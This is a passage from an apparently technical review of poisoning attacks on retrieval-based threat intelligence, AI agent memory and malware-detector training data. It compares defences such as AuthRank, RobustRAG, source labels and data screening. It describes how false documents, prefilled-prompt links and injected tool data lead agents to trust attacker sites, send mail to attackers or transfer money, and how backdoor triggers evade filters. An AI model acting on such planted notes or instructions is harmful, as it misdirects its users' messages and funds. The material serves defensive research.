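The attack also worked on a task that resembles intrusion detection more than answering general-knowledge questions does. When the model had to decide whether the retrieved texts supported or refuted a claim, it gave the attacker's chosen verdict 97% of the time.

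Several simple defences did little:

- Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success from 97% to 87%.
- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had written each passage differently.
- Looking for unnatural text flagged too many honest documents, since the false passages were fluent.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five still left the attack succeeding on 41% of questions in one store, although only about one text in ten was then false.

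Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the attack either. Of 1,000 other questions, 0.3% retrieved a false passage, and none of the answers changed.

### False reports about new threats

Security teams increasingly give language models written threat reports, including blog posts that anyone can publish. An attacker can publish a post that denies a real threat, for example by claiming that a genuine software vulnerability doesn't exist. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) called this "negative" intelligence in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*.

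A false claim about a new malicious domain can be harder to check than one about an old song, because there may be no other sources on the domain. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invented blog post about a domain that an attacker planned to use later for malware. The post called the domain a harmless update server and said that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had flagged it, which would be true of almost any domain not yet used in an attack. An ordinary retrieval system read the post and answered that the domain was benign.

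Checking a report's style doesn't help much, because attackers can copy the format and vocabulary of real reports. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that people, whatever their background, couldn't tell generated threat reports from genuine ones. Comparing reports is also difficult because honest ones often disagree, so a filter that rejected every contradiction would discard a lot of honest intelligence. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that conflicting reports and unfamiliar new threats were among the most common reasons language models failed at this work, even with no attacker involved.

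An alternative is to judge the source. Khurana and colleagues tried this with security posts on Reddit, using each post's text and details such as its age, its length and the author's standing on the site. Their system classified posts as credible or not with 71.5% accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would get about 50%. Older posts tended to look more credible, which is a serious drawback when the newest warnings are the most valuable.

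### Scoring sources with AuthRank

AuthRank adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely cite each other, so Jia and colleagues had a language model infer the links. If a later document appears to continue the discussion in an earlier one, the system treats the later document as citing it, with a weight between 0 and 1. The authority of document *i* is

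*a*ᵢ = (1 − β)/*n* + β × Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ / *W*ⱼ) × *a*ⱼ.

Here *n* is the number of documents, the sum covers every document *j* that cites *i*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of that citation, and *W*ⱼ is the total weight of the citations *j* makes. The researchers set β to 0.85. A document therefore gains authority when other documents cite it, and gains more when those documents have more authority.

The system then lowers a document's authority by 1% for each month past a chosen age, which keeps old reports from crowding out new ones. It also adds the average authority of the author's earlier documents, so that a respected author's new report has some authority from the start. It rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

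To give the model five documents, the search still starts by finding the ten closest matches, and AuthRank then selects the five with the highest scores. The model also receives the scores, along with instructions to prefer sources with more authority.

Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on poisoned questions from one of the datasets in *PoisonedRAG*, with one to five false documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so the improvement comes from the citation scores alone.

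They also built a small collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and tried five questions, planting ten false excerpts for each.

| Group | Question | Planted answer | Best honest score | Best false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cozy Bear | Which country is it linked to? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| Fancy Bear | What kind of organisation is it? | An independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
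| Lazarus Group | Whom does it attack? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
| Scattered Spider | What is its purpose? | Security testing for companies | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Scattered Spider | What does the name mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

Some of the correct answers came from searches that found only one accurate article among the false ones. A majority vote would have got those wrong, so a source score can lead to a correct answer even when false documents outnumber accurate ones. For the fourth question, the search found only false excerpts, and the model declined to answer because none had much authority. In the test with the attacker's blog post, AuthRank changed the answer from "benign" to "unknown". This protects a network only if the software that receives the answer doesn't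 treat "unknown" as permission to let traffic through.

The researchers say that five questions are too few to estimate how often the method works. They also chose a favourable case, since the hacking groups are famous and the highest-scoring source in two of the tests was Wikipedia. Established sources are much less likely to cover a domain that an attacker registered yesterday. An attacker might also be able to add false information to a high-scoring Wikipedia page and have it trusted because of the page's score.

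Like the attacker's post, an honest first report of a new threat has nothing in the collection that builds on it yet, so it gets a low score if its author is also unknown. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how many honest reports AuthRank would suppress. A defender could reduce the harm by using the score only for claims that something is safe. Warnings from unknown authors would then still reach an analyst, but their reassurances wouldn't be enough to dismiss an alert.

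The most serious limitation is the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. Under the formula, a document that nothing cites has an authority of 0.15/*n*. If an attacker publishes ten follow-up posts that cite only that document, its authority rises to 0.15/*n* × (1 + 0.85 × 10), 9.5 times its original value. The posts don't need real citations, because a language model infers the links from their content and dates. Jia and colleagues list this "authority farming" as future work, and suggest starting from a small set of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree.

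### Answering from each document separately

When a language model reads five documents together, one persuasive passage can override the other four. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. A false document can then corrupt only one of the answers being combined. Voting among separately trained models applies the same principle to training data.

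For a task with fixed labels, the system takes a majority vote, and the defender can sometimes prove that the verdict is safe. Suppose the system retrieves ten records and the attacker can insert one, pushing out the lowest-ranked honest record. If the remaining nine records produce six votes for "malicious" and three for "benign", the attacker can raise the benign count only to four, whatever the false record contains. If the votes split five to four, the attacker can force a tie. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the remaining honest votes is larger than the number of false documents.

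Free-text answers are harder to count, because "state-sponsored" and "sponsored by a state" are the same answer in different words. *RobustRAG* extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword only once per answer, so an attacker can't raise a word's count by repeating it in a false document. The method then discards keywords with low counts and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest.

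Xiang and colleagues tested this on web search results, using 100 questions from each of several question sets. For each question, one of the ten passages was false. These are the results for Mistral 7B.

| Task | Correct with no attack | Provably correct whatever one passage contains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions on current events | 81% | 71% |
| Short answers on current events | 71% | 38% |
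| Short answers to general questions | 61% | 26% |

The guarantee is much stronger for multiple choice, which is encouraging for detectors because they also choose from fixed labels. The last column shows the worst case, and the system did better against actual attacks. On the short questions about current events, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 80% of the time with no defence and 15% with keyword counting. Across all the tests, *RobustRAG* kept the success rates of both poisoning and prompt injection to 15% or less. It took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

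Nobody has reported testing this defense on RAG-IDS, where it might reduce accuracy. Results from Apurba and colleagues imply a clean macro F1 of only about 0.17 when the model reads one record, compared with 0.27 when it reads five. Reading one record at a time also makes each answer easier to hijack with an injected instruction, though the attacker then controls only one vote. Xiang and colleagues let defenders put documents into small groups, which usually improves ordinary accuracy but weakens the guarantee because there are fewer votes.

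The guarantee disappears when half the documents are false. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* adds five passages per question, so retrieving ten documents wouldn't be enough. A defender can retrieve more, but only documents with useful information add votes for the correct answer. Limiting how many retrieved documents can come from one source may be more effective. That limit should apply to the original author, not to the feed that delivered the report.

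*RobustRAG* has another gap when a threat is new. If a document has no relevant information, the model answers "I don't know", and the system leaves that answer out of the count. Suppose the attacker's blog post is the only one of ten retrieved documents that mentions a new domain. The other nine give no answer, and the post's answer calls the domain benign. In the settings that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the remaining answers, or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With only one answer left, every keyword in it passes. The system can't certify this answer but would still give it. A defender can close this gap by requiring a minimum number of independent sources before the system calls anything benign.

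More recent methods try to combine separate answers with information about sources. *ReliabilityRAG* prioritises more reliable documents and offers a guarantee when the attacker can corrupt only a limited number. When there are many documents, it draws samples that favour reliable ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines the results. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is poisoned. These methods suit questions that several honest documents can answer. For a domain that only its owner has written about, the correct answer is "unknown", and the network's other controls must handle the traffic.

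## False "trusted" entries in an AI assistant's memory

Many AI assistants keep a memory, a collection of notes they write about a person's preferences, contacts and past tasks for use in later conversations. A retrieval store, by contrast, mostly holds documents that other people wrote. Researchers call an assistant an agent if it can also act, for example by sending e-mail or making payments. An attacker who gets one false note into an agent's memory can influence what the agent does weeks later without sending anything more.

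### How a claim becomes a trusted note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent saves notes to its memory. It may follow a request to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever looks useful. It may summarise a long conversation when it runs out of room and keep the summary. Some agents turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In all four cases, the model reads the user's words and any outside material as one continuous text, so a claim from a web page can end up among the user's real preferences.

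The researchers tested Hermes, which loads its notes into every new session, and OpenClaw, which reads its notes only when the model searches them. Neither agent reliably tracks where a note came from.

Suppose an assistant reads a web page and saves a note that a certain site is a supplier's trusted billing site. The note works like an allowlist entry, except that no administrator approved it and it probably has no expiry date. Its scope is also harder to predict than an allowlist entry's, as with a false document in a retrieval store.

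### Links that ask an assistant to trust a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to plant notes like this in AI assistants' memory. Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. The companies put such links behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and the prompt also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found over 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Free software for making these buttons is easy to find.

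All of these were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many answers changed. The attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and in several cases previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. The researchers probably missed many attempts, because they searched e-mail and the buttons are mostly on web pages. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), says "over 50 companies", mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

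Even a note that promotes an honest business can create a security problem. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known site. A criminal could use the same kind of link to promote a fake login page, though Microsoft found no case of this.

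### When an agent acts on a false address

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested the whole sequence from false note to harmful action. In one scenario, an attacker sends the user an e-mail with a false new address for a colleague. The agent reads the e-mail and saves the address. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four inexpensive language models. On average, the agents saved the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

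The attack succeeded least often, 28% to 63% of the time, against a design that treats its memories as examples of past tasks instead of facts. That design is still unsafe, because it followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections, which most of the other designs almost always ignored. Another combination of design and model acted on only 42% of the false notes, mainly because it had trouble carrying out the user's requests at all.

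An agent can also store a malicious note and never act on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a malicious instruction to one piece of data an agent received from a tool, then followed the agent through later tasks. In the banking tasks, the instruction was to transfer $10 to the attacker's account. Four of the five memory systems stored the instruction about 98% of the time. Yet across all five, the agent later obeyed it in only 15% to 46% of runs, or 30% to 71% after the researchers tuned the wording to each system. One system sometimes stored the full instruction but failed to retrieve it, because its search returned only short facts extracted from the text.

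The attack also weakened when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because the malicious note had to compete with them. On one system it stopped working, and on the others it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even that rate isn't safe for an agent that handles money, because runs averaged about 22 tasks, and on the system with the 5.3% rate the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

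### Keeping false notes out

Filters that look for injected commands are also a poor defence against false facts in memory. When Torres and colleagues used a language model to detect injections, it caught 85% of their commanding messages but only 6% of the polite ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own company's memory product. Its filter rejected none of 360 plainly worded false memories, which made up 1.2% of the store but reduced the accuracy of the assistant's answers from 85% to 30%. A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't help, because it can't detect a wrong account number without the right one to compare it with.

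Stricter rules about what to save are more effective. In the tests by Dash and colleagues, Hermes, which saves notes freely, stored the attacker's text 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the more cautious OpenClaw. For false facts presented as ordinary information, the rates were 64.5% and 8.3%.

Torres and colleagues had a language model score each proposed note on seven points, such as whether it could change the agent's behaviour and how trustworthy its source was. A second check looked for signs that the note had manipulated the first check, and a third reviewed notes again before the agent used them. Together, the checks reduced the attack's average success rate to less than 12% on three of the four language models and 20% on the other, and in most cases they had little effect on ordinary work. However, the simulated attackers didn't know about the checks, and a real attacker might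 learn to write notes that score well.

Developers also try to keep outside text separate from the user's instructions, as Microsoft does in its Copilot assistant. Some train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. However, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way still saved false memories in 49% of tests.

Separation may not stop the links that Microsoft found, either. Those links put a company's prompt in the box where the user normally types, so the software may treat it as the user's own words. A defender should check whether an assistant can save anything from a pre-filled prompt without asking the user.

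### Recording the source and asking the user

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of recording where each note came from. Six models each worked through 60 sessions as an office agent, reading documents that contained 150 planted items, including false payout accounts and billing contacts. In the first test, which had no defence, the notes carried no source label. In the second, the model could see a label showing whether each note came from the user or from outside. In the third, the software around the model also enforced the labels, preventing the agent from acting on an outside detail until the user approved it.

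| Model | Planted items saved | Acted on, no defence | Acted on, visible labels | Acted on, enforced labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels were almost enough for four of the models, but not for Llama or Terra, so a company that relies on labels alone would need to test them again whenever it changes models. Enforcement worked much more consistently. The remaining 5% on Llama came entirely from the one in ten false details that the simulated user approved. When the user approved half of them, the 5% rose to 15%.

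The attack worked best when the user had never given the agent the detail it needed. In all 990 cases where the model could see both a note from the user and one from outside, and used one of them, it chose the user's note. Users can therefore partly protect themselves by giving the agent important account numbers before anyone else does.

Even when nobody is attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user from 89–100% to 86%. Real suppliers also send new bank details by e-mail, and each such detail required one exchange with the user.

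How the agent asks for approval matters. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a design that shows the user the exact value and asks for approval to use it with one specific tool. A casual "yes" in conversation is much weaker evidence of consent. Dash and colleagues tested attacks that took effect when the user gave an ordinary affirmative reply, and OpenClaw saved the attacker's text in 68% of them.

The more cautious models in Motwani's test usually asked the user for the missing detail, so the user had no false value to approve. But a real person might answer by copying the account number from the attacker's e-mail, and the software would then record it as the user's own statement. Motwani varied only how often the user approved a false value, so the results don't cover this mistake.

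Labels can also get lost when an agent rewrites its notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that a summary of a malicious web page may look like the agent's own work. The paper proposes setting the label permanently when the agent first saves the material and copying it to everything derived from that material.

But if the software merges notes from different sources, this rule can make the user's own statements untrusted. This happened in Motwani's test of visible labels. Gemini completed 100% of requests on its own without labels but only 70% with them, partly because it had to ask again for details the user had already given. The enforced version avoided this problem by never merging trusted and untrusted notes.

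Some systems use the source only to rank notes. In the product that Karunanidhi tested, a note's score depended on its similarity to the question, plus a bonus if it came from a trusted source. At the default setting, the bonus could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false notes gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the wording of the question, so the bonus had no measurable effect. A larger bonus helped in some tests, but when the correct answers came from outside, it excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%.

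### Expiry and deletion

In Motwani's tests, notes from outside expired after 20 sessions. The first request that depended on a planted item came between 1 and 40 sessions after the agent read it, so expiry alone could stop only the later attacks. Expiry also removed genuine details. When Motwani applied it only to text the agent had copied word for word, it had no effect, because the agent's own notes about the text remained.

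Deleting a false note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it may then write new notes about what it did. Yang and colleagues looked at later tasks in which the agent received some form of the tuned instruction from memory. In 37% to 63% of those tasks, depending on the memory system, at least one copy was in a note the agent had written or changed after the original attack, so deleting the original would not have removed that copy.

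Most assistants let users view and delete their saved notes, according to Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues assume that few people check these notes regularly, which seems realistic for an agent that adds notes every day, sometimes while working in the background. Source labels would make cleanup much easier, since an administrator could delete everything that came from one malicious e-mail. Motwani found that this works only if the agent has kept the labels when writing its notes.

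### Payments and logins

The safest rule is that a saved note can never authorise a payment or a login, whatever its label. An agent could still use its memory to suggest a payee, but the payment system would check the account against a list that the agent can't edit.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes a trial on a test network in which a cryptocurrency agent sent a transfer to an address from its tampered memory instead of the one the user had specified. The attacker needed direct access to the stored memory, and someone with that access might also be able to change the labels showing where each entry came from. The check should therefore be outside the agent. A payment system that compared the recipient with the user's original request would still have blocked the transfer.

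Login systems also need to be separate from the agent's memory. One example from Dash and colleagues is a false note that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. The note can't weaken a login system that never uses that memory.

A false note can still cause harm when a person acts on the agent's work. When only outside notes were available and the labels were visible, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used those notes to carry out a request, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts, such as payment sheets. If someone then pays from the draft, the attacker gets the money. Showing the source next to each account number would at least give that person a reason to check it.

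## Screening data before training

A defender can search the training data for poisoned records and remove them before training. Some screening methods check whether a record's label is right, and others look for suspicious content. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label checks for mislabelled poison but warns that simple ones miss clean-label poison, in which the labels are correct. Defenders can still reasonably start with label checks, because they take less effort and their results are easier to interpret.

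### Comparing labels across sources

A company that takes its labels from one antivirus engine can compare them with other engines' labels for the same files, and set aside any file whose labels differ. This exposes a false label that an attacker planted in one source.

*MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, reports that requiring more antivirus engines to flag an app before labeling it malware makes the label more reliable but misses significantly more malware. If the missed apps then enter the training set labeled as benign, they can teach the model to treat malware as safe, which is what an attacker would want. Using two thresholds is safer. For example, a file might count as malicious if at least ten engines flag it, count as benign only if none do, and be left out of the training set otherwise.

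Using many antivirus engines seems to help. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes a test in which researchers submitted 30 altered pieces of malware to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged each one fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still enough to count as malicious under any usual rule. But when the researchers ran 13 engines themselves, they got malware past all 13 at once, and detectors trained on the false labels accepted up to 97% of the targeted malware. The best of six published defences they tried on the poisoned training sets lowered the attack's success rate only from 92% to 82%. Both rates include harmless programs that the detectors learned to flag.

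Agreement among antivirus engines is weak evidence that a label is correct when the engines copy one another. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that tools that merge the engines' verdicts on malware families may pass on a shared mistake instead of correcting it.

### Comparing a record with its neighbours

A defender with only one source of labels can compare each record with the records most like it. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the *k* training records closest to each record. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, set between a half and one, the record gets that label.

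They tested this on several datasets, including a spam dataset, using 100 training records from each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the spam classifier's error by 4.5, and relabelling returned it to about its original level. With no attack, relabelling raised the error slightly, probably because it changed some correct labels where spam and legitimate mail look alike. The method also needed a small trusted dataset to choose *k*.

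Relabelling training records to match their neighbours is risky for a malware detector. New malware that resembles harmless programs will have mostly benign neighbours, so the method would replace its correct "malicious" label with "benign". Removing the record or sending it to an analyst is safer.

The check also works only if false labels are a minority among each file's neighbours. In the earlier example of 20 malware families with 50 files each, an attacker flips 40 labels. If the attacker picks the 40 at random, nearly all of a flipped file's neighbours are still labelled "malicious", and the check catches it. If all 40 belong to one family, about eight in ten neighbours of any file in that family are labelled "benign", so the check approves the 40 false labels and flags the ten correct ones.

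As a partial remedy, *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests flagging a record if the majority label among its *k* nearest neighbours differs from the majority among its 2*k* nearest. In the example, this fails with *k* = 10 because all 20 neighbours come from the same corrupted family. With *k* = 49, the nearest neighbours are the rest of the family, mostly labelled benign. If the next 49 files are malware from other families, the majority among all 98 switches to "malicious" and the check flags the whole family. An analyst would still have to separate the ten correctly labelled files from the mislabelled ones.

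In a neighbour check, the measure of similarity can matter more than the details of the vote. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that flipped 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images, mostly by relabelling dogs as cats. It scored a neighbour check by its AUC, or how reliably the check ranked poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones. The AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, when similarity was measured with the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels. It rose to 0.967 with features from a public image model that had never seen those labels. The poisoned model had learned to place the mislabelled dogs near the cats, which made their labels look right.

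Malware detectors that use measurements like EMBER's have an advantage here, because fixed software computes the measurements from the file and the label can't affect them. A company that compares files using a neural network's internal features should take those features from a network trained on other data.

### Outliers, clusters and shared directions

A defender has to look at the content of records to find clean-label poison. An Isolation Forest counts how many random splits it takes, on average, to separate each record from the rest. The defender removes, say, the 2% of records that need the fewest splits, which can catch records with a trigger made of rare values. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that outlier detection can also select harmless records that happen to be unusual.

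Clustering can work because marked files share the trigger's values and may form a small, dense group. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) use this in a defence for security data, described in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. They keep only the most important features (16 for malware) and cluster the files labelled benign. They assume the largest cluster is clean and train a model on it and all the malware. They then add the clusters on which the model has the lowest loss, retrain it, and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters. Finally, they either discard the remaining clusters or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from clean files.

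The researchers tested this on a tenth of EMBER, or 60,000 files.

| Marked files in the training set | Attack success, no defence | After discarding clusters | After patching clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | Not reported |

Discarding clusters worked fairly well, though the 21% shows that some poison can get through. Patching did little to stop the attack, which at two of the poison rates succeeded more often than with no defence. But patching kept more of the honest data useful. The model falsely flagged about 1.6% of harmless files after patching and 2.1% after discarding, a difference of about 5,000 false alarms per million harmless files. On network traffic from a botnet, discarding clusters cut the attack's success rate from 51–88% to 6.5% or less.

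A method similar to patching may work better on text. Halloran and Bhatt (2026, *Be Kind, Rewrite*) used a language model to rewrite every training example, with known harmless examples as a guide. Across four language models, this lowered the average success rate of five backdoor attacks from 74.6% to 30.7%. In a timing test, rewriting made the whole process take about 38% longer.

Spectral signatures remove the records that lie farthest along the direction in which the data vary most, so they depend on the trigger producing that direction. Suppose that marked files make up a share ε of the files labelled benign, and the trigger shifts each of them by a distance *d* in the same direction. This adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance in that direction. If honest files hardly vary in that direction, and have a variance of σ² in the direction where they vary most, the trigger's direction comes out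 on top only when

*d* > σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

The method can find 6,000 marked files among 300,000 only if the shift exceeds about 7σ. It has almost no chance of finding six marked files, because the shift would have to exceed about 224σ. SPECTRE, a related method, first rescales the data so that honest records vary about equally in every direction, which makes smaller shifts easier to detect.

Researchers developed spectral signatures and SPECTRE for image classifiers, and apply them to the internal features of a network trained on the poisoned data. That network has learned the trigger, so its features separate marked records from the rest. Severi and colleagues explain that these methods do poorly on malware measurements because no model has adapted the measurements to the trigger. Using the poisoned model's features is the opposite of the advice for neighbour checks, which is to use independent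 features. When Dey and Islam used clustering to look for the mislabelled dogs, its AUC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on the independent ones.

### Testing what a record does to the model

A test that takes more computation, called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), measures a record's effect directly. The defender trains one model on a small trusted sample and another on the same sample plus the suspect record, then compares their mistakes on other trusted data. If the record makes the results clearly worse, the defender rejects it.

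The researchers who attacked SpamBayes also tested this defence, called RONI, using 20 training messages, 50 test messages and five repetitions. It caught every attack message full of everyday words and didn't flag any of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam message. But RONI couldn't recognise the messages designed to block one particular future e-mail, because that e-mail wasn't in the test sample.

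*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) adds that RONI can miss records that each do very little harm but work together. A defender can instead test a whole batch at once, such as everything from one contributor, which also requires far fewer training runs. With five repetitions per test, testing 600,000 records separately takes three million training runs, while testing them in batches of 1,000 takes 3,000. However, a good backdoor has almost no effect on results for ordinary data, so a batch containing the entire attack could still pass. RONI is therefore better at detecting sabotage than at detecting an attempt to get one threat accepted.

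### Which triggers screening finds

An October 2026 study, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured how well different triggers work and how easily screening finds them. The researchers used 120,000 training files from the 2018 version of EMBER and 208,000 from the 64-bit Windows programs in the 2024 version. They put a trigger in harmless files making up 1% of each training set (1,200 and 2,080 files). Within each dataset, the triggers used the same features (17 for 2018 and 19 for 2024) and differed only in their values. The researchers ran each test three times with a gradient boosting model and checked how many of the files containing the trigger an Isolation Forest found when set to flag 2% of records.

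The table gives the average results when the researchers chose carriers (the harmless files that hold the trigger) because they resembled malware. As in the earlier EMBER tests, the researchers measured attack success only on malware that a clean model caught.

| Values used in the trigger | EMBER 2018: attack success | EMBER 2018: marked files found | EMBER 2024: attack success | EMBER 2024: marked files found |
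|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence on the verdict | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Values near the top of each feature's range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values with little influence that also occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| A combination that fits real harmless files | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
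| Values typical of harmless files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The success rates come from models trained on unscreened data. The trigger made of rare values worked 97.9% of the time on the older dataset, but running the Isolation Forest before training would have removed every file containing it and so prevented the backdoor. The trigger made of a combination of values that fits real files worked 86.9% of the time, and the same filter would have removed none of the files containing it. A defender who tested the filter only against rare values would wrongly conclude that it catches every poisoned file.

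The other two filters mostly showed the same pattern. Clustering found 64% to 77% of the marked files for the first two triggers in the table and 27% to 44% for the next two. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% for the first two and 1% to 10% for the next two. Clustering was worse than the Isolation Forest at finding conspicuous triggers but often better at finding less conspicuous ones, so there is good reason to use both.

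The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of carriers. With randomly chosen carriers, the trigger with rare values succeeded 77.7% of the time on the older dataset but only 15.7% on the newer one, where no trigger the researchers tried exceeded 17.4%. An attacker therefore needs harmless files that look like malware to the model but that antivirus engines still label benign. They could probably write such files themselves, though the study didn't test this.

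The researchers changed the measurements that describe each file and didn't modify any real programs. Some of these triggers might break real programs, as happened to about half of the malicious programs in the earlier experiment by Severi's team. Results also varied between runs. The 79.3% in the table has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so small differences between the quieter triggers may be due to chance.

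### What screening throws away

At the 2% setting, the filter removes 12,000 records from a full training set of 600,000. The table shows the best possible result, in which the filter finds every poisoned record.

| Poison rate | Poisoned records | Honest records discarded | Honest records discarded per poisoned one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 11,400 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 11,940 | 199 |
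| 0.001% | 6 | 11,994 | 1,999 |

At a poison rate of 1%, half of the data the filter discards is poisoned, but at 0.001%, only 0.05% is, even if the filter catches every poisoned file. The filter discards just as much data when there is no attack. At the lower rate, an analyst who spent five minutes on each discarded file would need 1,000 hours to find the six poisoned ones.

Six records may be too few for a general backdoor, but attacks that target a single program can succeed with very little poisoned data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, detectors accepted about 54% of the targeted malware when the poison for each target made up 0.004% of the training set, which would be 24 files out of 600,000.

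A filter that removes unusual files will also remove some honest ones, starting with those least like the rest of the collection. Most harmless programs in a large collection resemble many others, because they come from the same few companies and development tools. But a driver for an old laboratory instrument or a program that one company wrote for its own accounts may resemble nothing else in the collection. Other honest programs are unusual because they share traits with malware, such as compressed code or the ability to control another computer.

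Suppose the training set has 300,000 harmless files, 15,000 of them from rare programs, and screening discards 12,000 of those 15,000. The defender has lost 4% of the harmless files but 80% of the rare ones. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because rare programs are also rare in the test set. But the detector has few examples of these programs left to learn from, so it is more likely to flag them. Customers who depend on a flagged program may then add it to an allowlist, which creates another trusted entry that somebody has to protect. Losing the rare files could also help an attacker whose poison survives screening, because a trigger needs fewer marked files when few ordinary files resemble them.

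Screening can delete a lot of clean data along with the poison. Dey and Islam measured how many clean images each screening method deleted to find 90% of the 1,500 false labels in an attack on pictures of trucks. Out of 50,000 images, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 clean ones, clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. A check that compared each image with the average of every class, using independent features, deleted only 69. With dogs and cats, which look more alike, that check deleted 2,082, and neither SPECTRE nor spectral signatures could find 90% of the poison even by deleting half of every class. Malware and harmless software also overlap, so the results of screening them would probably be closer to those for dogs and cats.

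A filter can do worse than chance. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested one that deleted about 20,000 of 50,000 images but removed only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 200 of them.

Their own method needs a few examples that an expert has checked. With two confirmed poisoned images and 20 confirmed clean ones, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average while deleting fewer than 1,000 images in total. It was less effective against backdoors, where attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%. The clean examples had to cover every class. When the researchers picked them at random, the method deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200. For malware, this suggests the confirmed clean files should include some rare software.

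A defender can also keep flagged files out of training without deleting them. If analysts later confirm that one is poisoned, they can use it as an example when searching for other poisoned files.

### An attacker who knows the filter

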